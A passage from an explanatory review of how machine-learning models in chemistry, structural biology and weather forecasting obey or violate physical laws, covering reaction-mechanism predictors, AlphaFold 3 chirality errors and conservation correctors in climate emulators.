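Yet Joung and colleagues report that only 69 percent of Graph2SMILES's outputs were valid molecules. Only 31 percent preserved all the atoms other than hydrogen, and 14 percent conserved hydrogens and electrons as well. A version that wrote out every hydrogen did little better, at 17 percent. These figures are hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 89 percent, because the recorded steps balance, so a correct prediction must too. The figures probably include many lower-ranked guesses. A user could discard the unbalanced guesses by counting atoms, which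 takes almost no computation. This is an independent check on a text model but not on FlowER, which passes it by design.

FlowER's design helped more when data were scarce. After training on only 500 reaction steps, it ranked the correct step first about 35 percent of the time, while Graph2SMILES almost never did. When Joung and colleagues fine-tuned FlowER on 32 examples of a new reaction type, its accuracy on whole mechanisms exceeded 80 percent for 11 of the 12 types they tested.

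Reactions that involve metals can still be difficult to predict. Negishi coupling uses a palladium catalyst, and in one step a carbon group moves from zinc to palladium. FlowER's patent data had no example of this step, and the model predicted it correctly only 27 percent of the time before fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues also name Negishi coupling as a reaction that may need broader training data. FlowER represents a catalyst as another molecule in the matrix, but it has no input for temperature or concentration, which can decide whether a reaction works.

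### Editing molecules or writing them from scratch

A more common benchmark, USPTO-480K, tests only whether a model predicts the main product of a patent reaction. Graph2SMILES, a text model without built-in conservation, gets 90.3 percent right, slightly more than Neural Petri Flow's 87.7 percent. NERF, an older model that redistributes electrons and conserves atoms, has the best score, 90.7 percent.

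Escrig Molina and Probst also ran Neural Petri Flow on this benchmark without its limit on the number of bonds. Its accuracy barely changed, and only 5 of its 40,000 predictions broke the limit. The network had learned to follow the limit almost perfectly, and building it in rules out the few remaining violations.

Larger differences appeared on unfamiliar molecules. In *Mechanistic Reaction Prediction via Discrete Flow Matching on Graph-Structured Electron Occupation*, Nguyen, Susanu and colleagues (2026) trained several models without the heaviest products and then tested them on those products. The models that write SMILES lost accuracy as the molecules grew, while their own model, MAELLE, which moves electron pairs, remained stable. MEGAN, which edits the starting molecules and is free to add atoms, also remained stable, so conservation is probably not the main reason for MAELLE's advantage.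 MAELLE and MEGAN both change only part of a large molecule, while a model that writes SMILES has to write out the whole molecule without a mistake.

### Records with missing molecules

Requiring exact conservation causes problems when the data don't balance. *Rxn-INSIGHT*, a program for analysing reactions, gives the example of a record in which benzaldehyde (C₇H₆O) becomes benzoic acid (C₇H₆O₂). The reaction is real, but the record leaves out the substance that supplied the second oxygen. Many other records omit by-products such as water or a salt. A model that can't create atoms can't reproduce the benzoic acid record, and an atom count would wrongly reject it.

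Joung and colleagues used their templates to fill in the missing molecules. When a step needed a second copy of a molecule that the patent listed only once, they included both copies from the start. This method works only for reactions that chemists understand well enough to write templates for, and the final dataset contained about a quarter as many reactions as the original collection.

MAELLE can instead learn from ordinary records, because Nguyen and colleagues gave it two more moves, one that adds a pair of electrons and one that deletes a pair. It still conserves all non-hydrogen atoms, but no longer conserves electrons exactly. Neural Petri Flow also conserves all non-hydrogen atoms, so its predictions include by-products that the records omit. Those by-products can't be checked against the same records.

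Users of these models must also supply every molecule that takes part. *Teaching Language Models Mechanistic Explainability Through MechSMILES* (2025) describes the same limitation in a language model whose software rejects any move that would create an atom. In one patent reaction, two steps each needed a carbonate ion to remove a proton, but the record listed only one carbonate ion. FlowER used bicarbonate, a much weaker base, for the second step. Every step balanced and the product matched the record, but the mechanism was doubtful.

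Extra molecules are less of a problem. When Cao and colleagues added four unneeded copies of a reagent or solvent to BOOKKEEPER's input, its accuracy on single steps fell from 86.9 to 84.3 percent.

### Balanced reactions that don't happen

A predicted reaction can be balanced and still be wrong. A prediction that nothing happens always passes a balance check, and so does the reverse of any balanced reaction, even if it would never happen in practice. Ethanol and dimethyl ether contain the same atoms and electrons, so a balance check can't determine which of them a reaction will produce. Mirror-image forms of a molecule also have the same bond-electron matrix, so comparing matrices can't distinguish them.

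To find out whether a balanced reaction is plausible, chemists calculate energies. The difference in free energy between products and reactants, ΔG, determines how far the reaction can go. At equilibrium, the ratio of products to reactants in a simple conversion of one molecule into another is

K = e^(−ΔG/RT)

where R is the gas constant and T the temperature. The speed depends on the energy barrier ΔG‡, the height of the transition state, which is the highest point on the easiest path between reactants and products. The standard estimate of the rate constant is

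k = (k_BT/h) e^(−ΔG‡/RT)

where k_B and h are Boltzmann's and Planck's constants. At room temperature, half of the molecules react within about a minute if the barrier is 20 kcal/mol. If it is 30 kcal/mol, this takes about 35 years. Both reactions could have the same balanced equation.

Energy calculations also depend on balance. A water molecule has a total energy of about −76.4 hartrees, or −48,000 kcal/mol, so a mechanism that loses one gives a meaningless energy difference. Because FlowER's steps balance, Joung and colleagues could use density functional theory to compare the two branches of the ten-step mechanism. The calculation favoured the product that the patents report as the major one, in a ratio of 8 to 2, which is encouraging but covers only one reaction.

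Detailed balance is another check on models that predict rates. At equilibrium, every step must run forwards as often as backwards, so the ratio of its forward and backward rate constants must equal its equilibrium constant, K. If A can turn into B, B into C, and C back into A, multiplying the three forward rate constants must give the same result as multiplying the three backward ones. A model that predicts each rate separately can fail this test. Rates calculated from a single energy for each molecule and each transition state pass automatically, just as forces derived from an energy do no net work around a loop. The test doesn't apply to FlowER, because the number of times it generates a product is not a reaction rate.

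Barriers are much harder to calculate than energy differences, because someone must first find the transition state. According to *GoFlow* (2025), quantum-chemical searches for transition states are often infeasible for larger molecules. In *Flow matching for reaction pathway generation*, Tuo, Chen and Li (2026) trained a model, MolGEN, to propose transition states in about a second. Barriers from its most accurate version differed from the reference calculations by 2.8 kcal/mol on average, an error that changes the predicted rate at 70 °C by a factor of almost 60. Some of the reference data were also wrong. Of the 33 reference transition states that MolGEN failed to find, 6 were invalid and another 23 failed a test of whether they connected the right molecules.

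Tuo and colleagues then used MolGEN to explore how a small organic peroxide breaks down. It generated 59 different products, all balanced by construction. Quantum-chemical calculations confirmed a transition state leading to the intended product for only 14. The other 45 reactions could still be possible, since the search may have missed their transition states. Refining MolGEN's predicted reactions took 12 optimization steps per reaction, compared with 1,156 for an older method. These counts exclude the calculations that confirm which molecules a transition state connects.

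A laboratory experiment tests the whole prediction, including effects that the calculations leave out. It can also check general-purpose language models, which have no conservation law built in. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* reports that, in 31 days, Google's Gemini 4 and the company's own AI system devised a new one-pot process for making drug-like molecules and confirmed in the laboratory that it works.

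## Predicted structures of proteins and drug molecules

Most drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. Chemists call a small molecule that binds this way a ligand, and predicting where and how it sits is called docking. Older docking programs search for a good fit using approximate formulas for the forces between atoms, while learned methods train on experimental structures. The newest learned models, such as AlphaFold 3 from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, are called co-folding models because they predict the protein's shape and the ligand's position together.

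A predicted structure gives every atom a position, so it allows many more checks than counting atoms and electrons, which can't detect a molecule with the wrong shape.

### What a structure shows without an experiment

Docking must not turn the ligand into a different molecule, so the output must have the same atoms, bonds and chirality (handedness) as the input. Four different groups can be arranged around a carbon atom in two ways that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. The two forms are different substances, and often only one works as a drug.

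To determine the handedness, a program can take the arrows a, b and c from the central atom to three of its neighbours in a fixed order and calculate

V = a · (b × c)

For a = (1, 1, 1), b = (1, −1, −1) and c = (−1, 1, −1), V is 4. Changing the sign of every x-coordinate gives the mirror image, for which V is −4. All the distances between atoms stay the same, so checks on the ligand's bond lengths, angles and energy give the same results for both forms.

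Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023), in *PoseBusters*, combined these and other checks in a program of the same name:

| Property | Requirement | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical formula and bonds | same as the input | exact |
| Handedness, and arrangement around double bonds | same as the input | exact |
| Bond lengths and angles | at most 25 percent outside the usual range | statistical |
| Aromatic rings and carbon double bonds | atoms within 0.25 Å of a flat plane | statistical |
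| Strain energy | at most 100 times the average for 50 relaxed shapes | statistical |
| Distance between ligand and protein atoms | more than 0.75 times the sum of their radii | statistical |
| Overlap with the protein | less than 7.5 percent of the ligand's volume | statistical |

The statistical limits are loose because real structures vary and experimental ones contain errors. Buttenschoen and colleagues cite a survey that found overlapping atoms in 81 of 305 high-quality experimental structures, and they set their limits so that nearly all experimental structures in their test sets pass.

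Loose limits allow some serious errors. A single bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.54 Å long, but one of 1.16 Å would pass, even though that is shorter than a triple bond. Goddard and Croll (2026) describe a similar problem with cyclohexane, a puckered ring of six carbon atoms. AlphaFold 3 predicted a flat ring like that of benzene, a different molecule with half as many hydrogens. Benzene's bonds are only about 10 percent shorter than cyclohexane's, so they would pass the length check. The published checks require aromatic rings to be flat but don't require other rings to be puckered.

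### Accurate positions, impossible molecules

Researchers usually score docking by the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), which is the square root of the average squared distance between predicted and experimental atom positions. By convention, a prediction succeeds if its RMSD is below 2 Å. This threshold is longer than most chemical bonds, so a badly distorted molecule can still count as a success.

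Buttenschoen and colleagues compared five learned methods with two older programs, Gold and AutoDock Vina. These are the success rates for five of the seven on 85 well-known complexes, many of which the learned methods had seen in training:

| Method | Type | RMSD below 2 Å | Also passes every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDock | learned | 72% | 47% |
| Gold | older | 67% | 64% |
| TankBind | learned | 59% | 5.9% |
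| AutoDock Vina | older | 58% | 56% |
| Uni-Mol | learned | 45% | 12% |

DiffDock had the highest score when only accuracy counted, but two older programs, Vina and Gold, scored higher when predictions also had to be valid. On 308 newer complexes that none of the learned methods had trained on, Vina produced accurate and valid predictions in 58 percent of cases, Gold in 55 percent, and DiffDock in 12 percent. For proteins unlike those in the training data, the learned methods produced almost no accurate and valid predictions.

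Three of the five learned methods, including DiffDock and Uni-Mol, used equivariant networks. Equivariance didn't prevent invalid predictions, because a physically impossible molecule is still impossible after it is rotated.

Some errors were easy to repair. The researchers held the protein still and let the ligand relax under a force field, a set of formulas for the forces between atoms. This made many more of the learned models' predictions valid and sometimes improved the ligand's position. In one case, the RMSD fell from 2.0 to 1.1 Å. DiffDock still performed worse than the older programs.

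Co-folding models have since become more accurate than the older programs. According to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, AlphaFold 3 places 80.5 percent of ligands within 2 Å on a later version of the benchmark, and 93.2 percent when given the pocket's location. Vina reaches about 60 percent when given the location.

Validity has improved less consistently. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, applied six checks like those in PoseBusters to predictions for 541 recent structures. About 58 percent of AlphaFold 3's predictions passed all six, compared with 43 percent for their own model, Boltz-1, and 27 percent for another co-folding model, Chai-1.

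A newer model, Isomorphic Labs' IsoDDE, appears to have solved this problem, but the company's report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026), doesn't explain how. Goddard and Croll discuss a figure in the report that shows how success rates changed when predictions with invalid geometry counted as failures. AlphaFold 3's rate fell from 42 to 13 percent and that of Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, from 38 to 34 percent, while IsoDDE seemed to produce no invalid structures.

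### Why AlphaFold 3 gets handedness wrong

AlphaFold 2 built a protein from one rigid frame per amino acid and angles that described how each side chain rotated around its bonds. The network module that did this was equivariant, and training included carefully tuned penalties for impossible geometry. This approach suited proteins, which consist of a small set of standard parts, but it was awkward for drugs, which can have almost any structure.

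In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) replaced AlphaFold 2's structure module with a diffusion model that moves individual atoms. The network learns details such as bond lengths by removing small amounts of noise from the atoms' positions, and it learns the overall arrangement by removing large amounts. The network is not equivariant. It learns about orientation from randomly rotated and shifted structures, much as PET learned to predict forces without built-in rotational symmetry.

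Wohlwend and colleagues point out a possible flaw in this procedure. Training lines up the predicted and true structures before comparing them, so the network's prediction can be in any orientation. But when the network generates a structure, each step moves the atoms part of the way from their current positions to the predicted ones. Suppose two atoms are at x = 1 and x = −1, and the network predicts the same pair turned by 180 degrees. A step that goes halfway would put both atoms at zero. Boltz-1 avoids this by lining up the structures before every step, although the alignment made little difference in the final model.

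AlphaFold 3's chirality errors are more likely to come from the loss of rigid parts than from the loss of equivariance. Moving atoms individually can convert a left-handed centre into a right-handed one, whereas turning a side chain about its bonds can't. The loss of equivariance is probably not the cause, because rotating a molecule never changes its handedness.

AlphaFold 3 receives a reference structure of the ligand with the correct handedness, but its predictions don't always preserve that handedness. For the PoseBusters benchmark, Abramson and colleagues generated 25 predictions per complex and ranked them by the model's confidence score, which they divided by 100 if the ligand had the wrong handedness or overlapped the protein. The top-ranked predictions still had a handedness error rate of 4.4 percent.

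Ranking the predictions can help only if at least one of them is right. If each prediction for a ligand had an independent 50% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 25 would be wrong is about 1 in 34 million. Most of the remaining errors must therefore come from molecules that the model gets wrong almost every time.

The error rate is much higher for mirror-image peptides. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed (L) amino acids, but drug designers are interested in short chains of right-handed (D) ones, which tend to be more stable. *Has AlphaFold 3 Solved the Protein Folding Problem for D-Peptides?* reports 3,255 experiments in which AlphaFold 3 got the handedness of amino acids wrong 51 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Generating more predictions didn't help, and the model's confidence scores didn't reveal the errors. If each amino acid independently has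 a one-in-two chance of being right, a chain of ten will be entirely right only once in 1,024 attempts, so the predictions being ranked seldom include a correct one.

*HighRes_Builder* instead reports that AlphaFold 3 consistently turns D-amino acids into L-amino acids. That would make nearly every amino acid in a D-peptide wrong, rather than half of them, so the two studies differ on the pattern of errors. In both, the model doesn't reliably follow the handedness it is given.

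Mirror symmetry would allow an exact test of predicted structures. Replacing every molecule in a complex with its mirror image also mirrors the correct structure, to any precision that matters in chemistry. A tester could therefore check whether a model's prediction for a D-peptide on a natural protein mirrors its prediction for the matching L-peptide on the mirror-image protein, without knowing the correct structure of either complex.

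Sugar chains are also difficult to predict. In *Physical Implausibility of Carbohydrate Ligands in Results of Deep Learning-Based Cofolding Methods*, Luthfi, Simpkin and colleagues (2026) inspected 900 AlphaFold 3 predictions for 15 sugar chains by hand and found at least one error in 85.8 percent of them, usually in chirality. The error rate per chiral centre could be much lower. Many sugar units have about five chiral centres, so a chain of four has about 20. If each centre had a 9 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 85 percent of these chains would contain an error.

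### Steering a prediction away from errors

Wohlwend and colleagues developed a remedy called steering, which acts while the model is generating a structure. If the model normally produces a structure x with probability p(x), steering aims for

p_steered(x) ∝ p(x) e^(−λE(x))

where E is zero for a valid structure and grows with each violation, and λ sets the strength. For two atoms in separate molecules, with radii r₁ and r₂ and a distance d between them, the penalty for overlapping is

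E = max(0, 0.725(r₁ + r₂) − d)

Carbon has a radius of about 1.7 Å, so two carbon atoms incur no penalty when they are more than 2.47 Å apart. At 2 Å the penalty is 0.47, and reducing the penalty pushes the atoms apart. Similar penalties apply to bond lengths, the flatness of double bonds, and handedness. The program generates several candidate structures at once and nudges each towards lower E at every step. Every three steps, it favours the candidates whose E has fallen.

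Steering resembles a soft constraint, but it applies the penalty during generation instead of training. Switching it off gives the raw output.

Steering raised the share of Boltz-1's predictions that passed all six checks from 43 to 97 percent. The checks aren't independent of the steering, because its penalties cover the same properties and both take their normal bond lengths and angles from the same software.

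Goddard and Croll tested steering differently, by predicting how 52 antiviral drugs would bind to a protein from HIV. Without steering, Boltz-2 got the handedness wrong somewhere in 27 of the drugs. With steering, it made this error in only 3 of the 50 they could analyse. The other two steered predictions contained bonds that the input did not have, and in one such case an oxygen atom was 5 Å from its place in a ring. They also inferred each drug's number of hydrogen atoms from its predicted shape, and the result was wrong for 16 drugs without steering and 9 with it. Many of these drugs don't target this protein, so the test measures whether the models preserve a drug's chemistry, not whether they place it correctly.

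For sugar chains, Luthfi and colleagues found that steering reduced the share of predictions with chirality errors to 1 percent. But 22.1 percent had another kind of error, an improperly arranged sugar unit, compared with 0.9 percent for AlphaFold 3. Most of the new errors involved the sugar sialic acid.

The same researchers tested a remedy that specifies the bonds between sugar units in AlphaFold 3's input. It removed all the chirality errors from the 13 chains they could test, but also deleted an oxygen atom from the end of every chain. The position of that atom distinguishes two forms of the sugar, called α and β, so the model gave the same structure for both. Counting atoms would reveal this error, which a check of the remaining atoms' handedness would miss.

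Steering corrects the molecule in most cases, which matters if the structure is used in a later simulation. There is less evidence that it improves the ligand's position, since Boltz-1 was about as accurate with steering as without it. Goddard and Croll suspect that steering acts too late, because an earlier part of the network has already determined which parts of the ligand and protein interact. A direct test would use drugs for which only one mirror-image form binds. If the steered model placed both forms in the pocket with equal confidence, steering would have corrected the handedness without making the model use it to predict binding.

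A hard constraint might avoid the timing problem. *Physically Valid Biomolecular Interaction Modeling with Gauss-Seidel Projection* (2025) adds a layer that moves the atoms to a valid arrangement, then trains the whole model with this layer in place so the network can adapt to the correction. The model always produces structures that are valid under its own rules. It needs two diffusion steps instead of 200, runs about ten times faster, and has competitive accuracy.

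### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether co-folding models respond to the forces that hold a ligand in place. They altered the protein or the ligand so that binding should weaken or stop, then checked whether the prediction changed. Like the mirror tests for fluid surrogates, this test compares two runs of the same model, but the expected change comes from chemical reasoning instead of an exact symmetry.

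Their main example was CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids in the pocket help to hold it. The researchers identified the 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP and replaced them in three ways:

- with glycine, which has no side chain beyond a hydrogen atom, so the pocket loses its grip on ATP
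- with phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water, so the pocket fills up
- with amino acids as different as possible in size and polarity, such as tryptophan in place of alanine

They ran AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1, Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom on each version. They also altered ATP itself by replacing its negative phosphate groups with positively charged ones, which the positive pocket should repel. To check their expectations, they ran molecular dynamics simulations that encouraged the ligand to enter and leave the pocket, and measured how often it was bound:

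| Change | Bound in simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | all in the pocket |
| Glycine | 42% | all in the pocket |
| Phenylalanine | 0% | two entirely in the pocket, two shifted but still close to it |
| Dissimilar amino acids | 0% | still in the original site |
| ATP with charge +1 | 0% | little change |
| ATP with charge +3 | 0% | two partly displaced, two with little or no change |

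The models might have memorized CDK2 with ATP, which was in their training data. The researchers therefore repeated the three replacements on MEK1 bound to a drug-like inhibitor, a structure that none of the models had trained on. Three models kept the inhibitor in almost the same position every time. The fourth, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, had failed to place it correctly even in the unaltered protein.

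They then applied the replacements to 285 complexes from a standard test set and tested only AlphaFold 3 on them. More than half of the ligands it had placed correctly stayed within 2 Å of their original position after the pocket was altered. Even among predictions with a confidence score above 80, 42 to 52 percent were within 2 Å for the altered proteins, compared with 78 percent for the unaltered ones.

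This is probably because the models rely heavily on related proteins. Before making a prediction, they search a database for similar sequences and, in some cases, similar structures. CDK2 has 298 amino acids, so changing 11 of them barely affects which relatives the search finds, and those relatives still bind ATP.

The glycine result is weaker evidence than it seems. In the simulations, ATP still spent 42 percent of its time in the altered pocket because it could also bind to the protein's backbone, so placing it there is not clearly wrong. The two percentages correspond to a difference in binding energy of only about 0.5 kcal/mol, which is surprisingly small for the loss of 11 side chains, so the simulations may not be very precise. No experiment tested whether the altered proteins bind ATP or still fold.

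A model can also respond too soon. In another test, the researchers added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which blocks the hydrogen bonds that hold it in its protein. Chai-1 moved the sugar out of the pocket after the first methyl group, which Masters and colleagues describe as the expected response. But in their own simulation, the sugar was still bound 81 percent of the time after the first methyl group, and this fell to 6 percent only after the second. Boltz-1 kept the sugar close to its original site even after every position was blocked.

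Geometric checks would miss many of these errors because they test whether the atoms could be arranged as predicted, but not whether anything would keep them there. Glycine leaves more room in the pocket, so there are no obvious overlaps, and ATP can have normal bonds and the right handedness. When the phosphates were replaced, the researchers saw no overlaps or unrealistic shapes in any of the predictions, yet the altered molecule never appeared in its original position in the simulations.

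The other two replacements often produced overlapping atoms, which PoseBusters could flag. Steering could remove the overlaps but leave the ligand in a pocket where it doesn't belong, and the structure would then pass the checks.

Detecting the error requires an estimate of the forces or energies. A simple test would be to look for like charges placed close together, but it couldn't have a sharp cutoff because the repulsion depends on the surroundings. Two single positive charges 4 Å apart have a repulsion energy of about 83 kcal/mol in a vacuum and about 1 kcal/mol in water, with a protein pocket somewhere in between. Masters and colleagues recommend starting with quick checks like this, repeating the prediction with small changes to the input, and using free-energy calculations or experiments for important decisions.

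The same weakness can appear with natural proteins. Cereblon, a human protein, has an open shape on its own and a closed one when certain drugs bind to it. Abramson and colleagues report that AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape in both cases. Because the closed shape is real, checking its geometry wouldn't show that it is the wrong prediction for cereblon without a drug.

Later studies have found related problems in Boltz-2. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared predicted and measured changes in protein shape from replacing a single amino acid. Boltz-2 and AlphaFold 3 had similarly limited accuracy, particularly for mutations with large effects. *Reliability of AI Methods in Drug Discovery* tested Boltz-2 on large sets of compounds for two proteins and found that it did not consistently predict a single binding site. For the top 100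 compounds, its predicted binding strengths did not correlate with those from physics-based simulations.

IsoDDE may do better. Isomorphic Labs reports that it more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the complexes least like the training data. But a model can be accurate on unfamiliar proteins and still place a drug in a pocket that no longer binds it. IsoDDE is proprietary, and Scientific American reports that developers of open-source tools have to guess how it works. Independent researchers therefore can't easily repeat the binding-site test on it.

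## AI weather and climate models

An AI weather model takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts its state a few hours later, typically six. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input extends the forecast to days, and some models can continue this way for decades or centuries. Most AI weather models learn from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based forecasting model. They usually use ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

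Conservation laws are among the few checks available today for a climate projection for 2080, which, unlike a ten-day forecast, cannot be compared with observations for decades.

### Budgets for air, water and energy

Almost no dry air (air without its water vapour) enters or leaves the atmosphere on the timescales these models simulate, so the total mass of dry air should stay constant. Dividing the surface pressure by the acceleration due to gravity gives the mass of air above each square metre, about 10,000 kg, of which only about 25 kg is water vapour. Subtracting the water vapour and summing over the globe gives the total mass of dry air.

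Water enters the air by evaporation, E, and leaves as precipitation, P, so the total amount W of water in the air obeys

dW/dt = E − P

In CAM6, a physics-based atmosphere model, global evaporation and precipitation each average 17.2 billion kg per second, according to Chapman and colleagues. Spread over the planet, this is about 2.9 mm of water per day, enough to replace all the water in the air every nine days.

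The atmosphere's energy consists of heat, gravitational energy, the latent heat of water vapour, and the kinetic energy of the wind. It changes through radiation at the top of the atmosphere and at the surface, and through evaporation and direct heating from the ocean and land.

*PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) points out that reanalyses don't close these budgets exactly. ERA5 regularly moves its forecasting model's state towards new observations, which can add or remove water and energy without a physical cause. An emulator that copied ERA5 perfectly would copy these imbalances too.

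Physics-based models can also have gaps in their energy budgets. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) found that its reference model, SHiELD, gains 1.13 watts per square metre (W/m²) that known sources don't explain. This would warm the air by about 3.5 °C a year if none of it escaped. On land, measured water budgets often don't balance.

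A tester has to measure the imbalance in the reference data before checking an emulator against it. In a year of CAM6 output, Chapman and colleagues found an average imbalance of 0.024 percent of precipitation, but individual six-hour steps were typically off by 2.2 percent because the output consists of time averages that don't line up exactly with the changes in storage. An imbalance of 2 percent in one step is therefore no evidence against an emulator, though a persistent imbalance of 10 percent would be.

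### From penalties to correctors

Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural Networks Emulating Physical Systems*, compared soft and hard constraints on neural networks that replaced a climate model's calculation of clouds and convection (rising warm air). The model simulated an imaginary planet covered by ocean. Energy, water, sunlight and infrared radiation each had to balance in every column of air.

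Without constraints, a network could violate these laws more than a simple linear regression did. Adding a penalty for violations reduced them, but the prediction error rose as the penalty's weight increased. In the version with a hard constraint, the network predicted all but four of the outputs, and fixed layers calculated the remaining four from the laws. This version obeyed the laws to about a billionth of a percent, and its error was within 3 percent of the best unconstrained network's.

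The constraint reduced the error in the combined heating and moistening of a column, a sum that appears in the energy law, but not the errors in the separate parts of that sum. Because those errors can cancel, the law still holds if one part is 3 units too high and another 3 units too low. Rainfall predictions didn't improve either. The four outputs calculated from the laws had larger errors than the rest until Beucler and colleagues gave them more weight in training. They warned that obeying the laws did not guarantee good predictions for the tropics of a warmer climate.

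Later emulators predict the whole atmosphere and correct its global totals. Two examples are ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, and emulators built with CREDIT, a software framework from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research. CREDIT's correctors adjust the surface pressure to conserve dry air, and they adjust the atmosphere's energy to close the energy budget. To close the water budget, each system multiplies precipitation everywhere by a single factor.

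Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* that century-long simulations motivated the constraints on air and water in ACE2. The emulator has since run stably for 1,000 simulated years with the same seasonal cycle repeated every year. Its developers report a realistic rainfall pattern and no drift in total atmospheric moisture. Chapman and colleagues, writing about CREDIT, cite earlier results in which conservation during training reduced precipitation bias and improved long-range stability.

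### Rainfall that shrank behind a closed budget

Encouraged by those results, Chapman and colleagues used the water corrector while fine-tuning CAMulator, an emulator of CAM6 built with CREDIT. After each six-hour step, the corrector multiplied the predicted precipitation by

r = (E − ΔW/Δt) / P

where E, ΔW/Δt and P are the network's own global totals for evaporation, the change in stored water, and precipitation. If r = 1, the raw output already balances. The loss compared the corrected output with the target, as in the earlier work.

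Every corrected field closed the water budget to within rounding error. Over 18 epochs (passes through the training data), the raw output nevertheless became much worse:

| | Start | After 18 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Correction needed, r − 1 | 2.4% | 24.1% |
| Error in total precipitation, raw output | −4.0% | −19.8% |
| Error in total precipitation, corrected output | −1.7% | −0.5% |

The corrected total even improved. The raw total was 19.8 percent too low, but multiplying it by 1.241 made it only 0.5 percent too low. Someone who checked only the finished output would have concluded that training was going well.

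Chapman and colleagues ruled out several other causes. The training data balanced, and rounding errors were far too small to explain the drift. The corrections for air and energy stayed near 0.01 percent, so the network had not become unstable in general. A second run drifted further, and some of its steps needed corrections above 60 percent.

The cause is in the corrector's formula. Let P now be the list of raw precipitation values in all the grid cells, and Q the total that the budget requires. The corrected output is

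C(P) = Q × P / (sum of P)

Multiplying every raw value by the same number a also multiplies the sum by a, so a cancels:

C(aP) = Q × aP / (a × sum of P) = C(P)

The corrected output, and therefore the loss, stays the same whether the network predicts half as much rain everywhere or twice as much.

A planet with two equal-sized cells shows the effect. Suppose the true precipitation is 4 in one cell and 1 in the other. Predicted evaporation is 6 and the air stores 1 more unit of water, so Q = 6 − 1 = 5. The table gives three raw predictions with the same pattern but different totals. The losses are mean squared errors.

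| Raw output | r | Corrected output | Loss on corrected output | Loss on raw output | (r − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 1.25 | 3.75 and 1.25 | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.75 and 1.25 | 0.0625 | 3.25 | 2.25 |
| 6 and 2 | 0.625 | 3.75 and 1.25 | 0.0625 | 2.5 | 0.14 |

The loss on the corrected output still penalizes the wrong pattern, because the ratio between the cells is 3 to 1 when it should be 4 to 1. But raw predictions of 4 and 1, 2 and 0.5, or 0.4 and 0.1 would all have a loss of zero, so this loss does not correct the raw total if something else changes it.

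This explains why the raw precipitation could drift, but not why it drifted downward. Chapman and colleagues didn't isolate the cause, but they suggest that training on other variables may have pushed precipitation down, since it shares weights with them. Training with squared error also tends to produce too little rain when a network can't predict exactly where a storm will be.

With any corrector of this kind, a loss that uses only the corrected output is unaffected by some changes in the raw output. If the raw output has p numbers and the law fixes one of them given the others, the corrected output has only p − 1 free numbers, so at least one kind of change in the raw output has no effect on it. This causes visible drift only if no other part of the loss controls that change. In CAMulator, the corrections for air and energy act on temperature, humidity and pressure, which training also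 constrains in other ways.

The 2021 design by Beucler and colleagues avoids the problem by having a neural network predict only some of the outputs and calculating the rest from them using conservation laws. But this means there are no raw predictions of the calculated outputs to inspect.

### Repairing the emulator

Chapman and colleagues resumed training from the damaged network, but they calculated the loss from the raw output and added a penalty of 0.1 × (r − 1)² for that output's imbalance. The corrector still adjusted the finished output. The required correction fell from 24 percent to below 1 percent within one epoch and stayed near zero for the next 64 epochs.

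Since the penalty directly rewards a small correction, the recovery of the raw precipitation total towards that of CAM6 is somewhat better evidence that the network had improved. To find out which change mattered, the group trained four more versions from a common starting point. This setup drifted faster than the original run:

| Loss calculated from | Penalty | Average correction needed |
|---|---|---|
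| corrected output | no | rose to 60–70% within an epoch, then partly receded |
| corrected output | yes | 0.5% |
| raw output | no | 1.1% |
| raw output | yes | 0.1% |

Either change alone prevented the drift. In the version with neither, raw precipitation fell about 40 percent below CAM6's. The other three versions differ too little to rank from a single four-epoch run of each. A practical advantage of using the raw output is that the result doesn't depend on a penalty weight.

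Chapman and colleagues tested only one emulator and one corrector, and measured the correction during training, not in a long simulation. They did not show that the corrected forecasts became worse or that the repair improved them, and they did not try a corrector that operates only after training. The drift could still do harm, because one global factor cannot repair errors in the regional pattern, and nobody has tested whether a long simulation stays stable with such large corrections.

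ACE2 uses the same formula for precipitation, applies it before calculating the loss, and does not penalize imbalance. Its published checks cover only the corrected fields, so it is unknown whether its raw precipitation drifted. Publishing the average value of r would largely settle the question.

### Nine measures of a ten-day forecast

Most weather benchmarks score the average error at each point. Kasteleyn and colleagues instead developed nine measures of whether a forecast is physically realistic, in three groups:

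- **Conservation:** how quickly the totals of dry air, water and energy drift.
- **Detail:** how the wind's kinetic energy is divided between large and small weather systems.
- **Balance:** whether wind, pressure and temperature fit together.

They applied these measures to ten-day forecasts for every day of 2020 from Pangu-Weather (Huawei), GraphCast (Google DeepMind), FuXi (Fudan University), NeuralGCM (Google) and HRES, ECMWF's physics-based forecast. NeuralGCM is a hybrid that solves the equations for large-scale air flow and uses a neural network for the rest. The AI models date from 2022 to 2024, so these scores don't cover the newest systems.

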